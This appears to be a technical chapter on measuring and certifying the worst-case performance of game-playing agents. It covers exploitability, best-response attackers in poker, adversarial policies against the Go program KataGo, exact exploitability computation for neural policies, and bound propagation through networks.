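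The gate game has value 1/2. An agent that always walks to the gate succeeds with probability 3/4 if a fair coin decides whether the gate opens, but its guaranteed success probability against an adversary is 0. Its exploitability is therefore 1/2, the largest possible in this game.

Suppose the agent instead walks to the gate with probability $q$ on each visit to the start and otherwise takes the safe route. For every $q$ below 1 it guarantees 1/2, because it eventually takes the safe route if the gate stays shut. Its exploitability is therefore 0 at $q=0.999999$ but 1/2 at $q=1$. Testing against the fair coin cannot distinguish these two agents, since both succeed almost exactly 3/4 of the time.

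Such a change can happen by accident. Many agents choose moves at random during training, and an operator may later make them always take the most likely move. This turns an agent with $q=0.9$ into one with $q=1$, and its guarantee falls from 1/2 to 0. The verifier therefore has to check the policy exactly as it will run, including how it rounds small probabilities.

If each trip back from the gate destroys the agent with probability 1/100, the guarantee is

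$$\frac{1-q}{2(1-0.99q)},$$

which changes smoothly with $q$ but drops steeply near 1.

| Probability $q$ of trying the gate | Guarantee, safe return | Guarantee, 1% loss on each return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.459 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.251 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Networks, memory and what the adversary sees

Most trained agents are too large for this calculation. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the policy is usually a neural network rather than a short table of moves. The verifier has to run the network in every reachable state, because a policy that behaves well in a million states can still fail in another.

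The agent's memory multiplies the number of states further. An agent with 20 bits of memory in a world of a million states gives an MDP with up to about $10^{12}$ states. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. If it carries 256 numbers of 32 bits each, it has up to $2^{8192}$ memory states, although play may reach only a small fraction of them.

Including the memory in the MDP's state also lets the environment see it, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose the environment can block one of two doors, and the agent chooses its door in advance by tossing a coin. If the environment cannot see that choice, the agent gets through with probability 1/2, as in the hiding game of an earlier section, but the calculation gives 0. The calculated value is still a valid lower bound, because an adversary that sees less can do no more damage.

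The true worst-case figure is harder to compute when the adversary cannot see the agent's memory. The adversary then faces a POMDP and must choose its moves using a probability distribution over what the memory might contain. If play has no time limit, it is undecidable in general whether the adversary can push the figure past a given threshold. If the game always ends within a bounded number of moves, a solver can find the adversary's best response by working backwards through the tree of all possible plays. The adversary must make the same move wherever it has seen the same events, so the solver weights the possible hidden situations by their probabilities under the agent's fixed policy and picks the move that is best on average. The tree may be exponentially larger than the graph of states.

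### What an attacker proves and what a certificate proves

Every attacker gives an upper limit on the agent's guarantee, and therefore a lower limit on its exploitability. In the gate game without losses, the agent with $q=0.9$ succeeds with probability 0.725 if the gate always opens and about 0.705 if a fair coin decides. These two results are consistent with a guarantee of 0.7, but a third attacker, which never opens the gate, shows that the agent guarantees at most 0.5. Testing more attackers can only lower this limit, and even after a thousand tests, the tester cannot rule out that an untried attacker would lower it further.

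A certificate has to cover every adversary at once. Here the verifier assigns the value 1/2 to the start and the gate and checks that neither the agent's random choice nor any environment move lowers this value on average. It must also check that play makes progress. Each visit to the start has a 0.1 chance of leading to the safe route when $q=0.9$, but no chance when $q=1$. At $q=1$ the same values therefore no longer prove anything, which is why the guarantee jumps.

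Many games, including poker, let the agent play either seat, and researchers then average over both. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the agent's policy is $\pi_1$ in the first seat and $\pi_2$ in the second. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

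The value $v$ of the game cancels out of the formula because we add the agent's shortfall in the first seat, $v-\min J$, to its shortfall in the second, $\max J-v$. The verifier can therefore measure exploitability without solving the game, which would be much harder. If the agent only plays one side, as in the gate game, $v$ doesn't cancel, so the verifier can still find the agent's guarantee but must solve the game to find its exploitability.

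### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers needed to measure worst-case loss early because tournament results can mislead. A program may beat all its rivals and still lose badly to an opponent that knows its strategy. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, note that the conventional best-response calculation visits the whole game tree. In two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, there are about $10^{14}$ decision points, and the calculation is just feasible. The program Cepheus plays this game with an 11-terabyte strategy. Its worst-case loss per hand is just under a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Cepheus looks up its moves in a table, so this worst-case figure covers every opponent.

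No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about $10^{160}$ decision points. For this game, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker knows the bot's strategy but not its cards, and it plays like this:

1. It gives equal probability to every pair of cards the bot could hold. There are 1,326 pairs in the deck, minus those that conflict with the attacker's own cards.
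2. After each move by the bot, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the bot would make this move with that pair, and rescales.
3. For each bet it considers, it calculates the expected winnings on the assumption that the bot either folds at once or that nobody bets again.
4. It makes the most profitable move.

The attacker plays legal poker, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response. Lisý and Bowling ran it for 50,000 hands in each seat against bots from the annual computer poker competition. The table gives the bots' losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, a scale on which a bot that folds every hand loses 750.

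| Bot | Attacker only calls or folds | Attacker may bet from the first round | Attacker may bet from the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Bot with exact card information | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Against the attacker, all four competition bots lose more than four times as much as a bot that always folds. In the 2016 competition, each match between the top three had a margin of less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, although the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

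The results also show that an attacker's failure can be weak evidence that a bot is hard to exploit. Letting the attacker bet in the first two rounds reduces its winnings against Hyperborean 2013 from 5,062 to 619, because its early bets make the bot fold. The last bot, which plays a slightly smaller game, beats the attacker when the attacker can only call or fold. In another setting, where the attacker could also bet the size of the pot or all its chips, it lost 536, but a full best response limited to the same bets wins 90. A bot that always calls has a true worst-case loss of about 50,000, but an attacker that can only call or fold wins nothing from it.

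The competition bots solve a simplified game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes, then translate real bets into the nearest ones in that game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to this translation, but Lisý and Bowling's own results suggest that the grouping of hands was the main cause. Against Hyperborean 2014, an attacker using only bets from the bot's simplified game, which need no translation, won 4,789, slightly more than with a wider choice of bets.

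### Attackers that learn

Local best response relies on a poker heuristic. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replace it with a neural network and a tree search, so the method works for almost any two-player zero-sum game. The attacker trains against the frozen agent and can use the agent's policy during its search. In games with hidden cards, it also uses that policy to infer which cards the agent probably holds.

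Leduc poker and Liar's Dice are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and in these games the attacker network found 86% to 97% of the true value. A near-perfect strategy for Leduc poker, which plays safely rather than trying to exploit its opponent, won only about 30% of what was possible against a weak agent. Testing an agent against a strong opponent is therefore not a good substitute for testing it against a best response.

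The larger games gave mixed results. In Go, the attacker learned to beat a copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues had trained, by steering the game to a final position that the agent's network wrongly judged to be won. In chess, it beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 steps but none that had trained for 100,000 or more. The chess agent was still weak. Even with search, it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker won no games at the beginning and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure was not a sign that the agents were robust.

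The method also takes a lot of computation. The experiments on chess and Go used 68 specialised processors for a day. For Leduc poker, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and the learned attacker takes 150 seconds, so the learned attacker makes sense only where an exact calculation is infeasible.

Exploitability is also the same for all agents that some adversary can always beat. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess agent that loses only to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns. The amount of training an attacker needs distinguishes the two, although it depends on the attacker as well as the agent.

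*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) gives a more recent example from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game for several players. It trained a separate attacker for each seat against frozen versions of an agent called Solly. Against more advanced versions in a three-player game, the attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round. Solly is therefore still exploitable by at least that much, and a better attacker might win more.

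### Go programs and their defences

Wang, Gleave and colleagues carried out the best-known attack on a strong agent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their attacker trained only on its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more positions per move.

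The first attacker beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing time. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo against this trick and trained a second attacker with less than 14% of KataGo's computing time. This attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% against the original KataGo at ten million steps per move.

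Amateurs beat both attackers, yet both attackers beat KataGo, which beats human professionals. An agent's average strength is therefore a poor guide to its performance in the worst case. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several other Go programs.

A program that plays Black and White equally often could in theory guarantee winning half its games. The ring attack shows that the patched KataGo can guarantee winning at most about 4% at 4,096 search steps.

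Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat all three. The first, by KataGo's developer, was to add positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version of KataGo through nine rounds, in each of which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network design was at fault.

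| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, 2023 version | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
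| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped the defender a great deal against one attacker (fourth and fifth rows), and a test against only that attacker at 4,096 steps would have given a success rate of 96%. But the last attacker of the series won 42% of games against the same defender at sixteen times as many steps.

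The attackers also needed fairly little computing time. The one in the first row used 6% as much as the defender, the one in the fourth less than 5%, and the one in the third 26%. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. But the defenders learned little that carried over, and a variation of the ring that hardly matters to a human could defeat them again. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Even then, a tester with only attackers could not show that the collection was large enough.

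### Exact answers for neural policies

Until recently, researchers who trained neural agents for games with hidden information mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games or relied on matches between agents in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that the largest game with an exact figure had 24,576 information states. An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far, which is all that the player's move can depend on. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, from September 2026, repeats the warning that matches can reward brittle agents that happen to exploit their opponents' particular flaws.

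Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) released a program that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are nine-cell versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

| Game | Information states | Game states | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | 11 seconds |
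| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 27 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, collisions lose the turn | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 47 seconds |
| Dark Hex, collisions lose the turn | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 47 seconds |

The standard library for such games, OpenSpiel, ran out of memory on all five on a machine with 256 gigabytes. The new program first lists, for each sequence of a player's own moves, the probability that the policy would make all of them. This list is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. The program then uses the list to calculate how much each sequence of the opponent's moves would earn against the policy, generating payoffs as needed instead of storing them. A single backward pass through the opponent's information states picks the best move in each.

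This gives a certificate for a neural network because the verifier can query the network at every information state and record the probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the procedure for an agent whose network has internal memory. The program replays the player's whole history of moves and observations through the network to rebuild its memory, reads off the probability of each move and then computes the best response. The memory adds no states because each information state already contains that history. The agent learned from an approximate model of the game, but the calculation uses the true rules, because an error in the model could hide the move that defeats the agent.

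Rudolph and colleagues used exact figures to compare seven training methods in 7,000 runs. Specialised methods, based on game theory and designed to avoid exploitable strategies, did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make successful moves more likely while keeping some randomness. Results depended heavily on the amount of randomness and were best when the bonus for random play was between 0.05 and 0.2. Common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. The researchers caution that four of their five games are similar and that longer training or different settings might change the ranking.

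The trained networks were still far from unexploitable. After ten million training steps, a learned attacker averaged about 0.14 per game against one of them in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where a win is worth 1. A solver that stores its strategy in a table reached an exploitability of about 0.0004 on the same game. For games of this size, the table-based solver is the better choice for an operator who needs a strong guarantee.

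### Bounding a network without visiting every state

Exact enumeration can handle games with about 27 million information states. At 100,000 network queries a second, querying the network at every state takes less than five minutes. An agent that reads 25 yes-or-no inputs has 33.6 million possible input combinations, which is still feasible. An agent that reads 40 has 32,768 times as many, and the same computer would need about 127 days.

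Beyond that, the verifier has to treat many inputs together. It can merge states into blocks, as in the abstract games of an earlier section, and prove a range for the network's output over each block. The environment, instead of the network, then chooses any probabilities within that range. The choice that is worst for the agent gives a lower bound on its guarantee, because the network's real behaviour is one of the permitted choices.

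The ranges are calculated layer by layer through the network. Suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, one unit computes $\max(0,a-b)$, another computes $\max(0,b-a)$, and the output is their sum. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for the output is 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive together. The calculated range always contains the true one, but it can be too wide because the calculation does not track how the units depend on each other, and this excess can accumulate in deep networks. Splitting the block into smaller ones narrows the range. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1/2, the calculated upper limit falls to 1.

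The effect of this looseness on the certified guarantee depends on the game. Suppose the network in the gate game also reads the brightness of a camera image, but walks to the gate with probability 0.9 at every brightness. If the verifier can prove only that the probability lies between 0.9 and 1, the range includes the agent that always walks to the gate, so the certified guarantee is 0. If it can prove an upper limit of 0.999, the certified guarantee is the full 1/2.

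With the 1% loss on each return trip, the agent's true guarantee is 0.459. An upper limit of 0.999 certifies a guarantee of only 0.045, and a limit of 0.99 certifies 0.251. The verifier then has to split the range of brightness into smaller blocks until the limit is close to 0.9. Splitting one input takes little compute, but if the limit depends on forty inputs and each needs splitting once, the verifier again has to check $2^{40}$ blocks.
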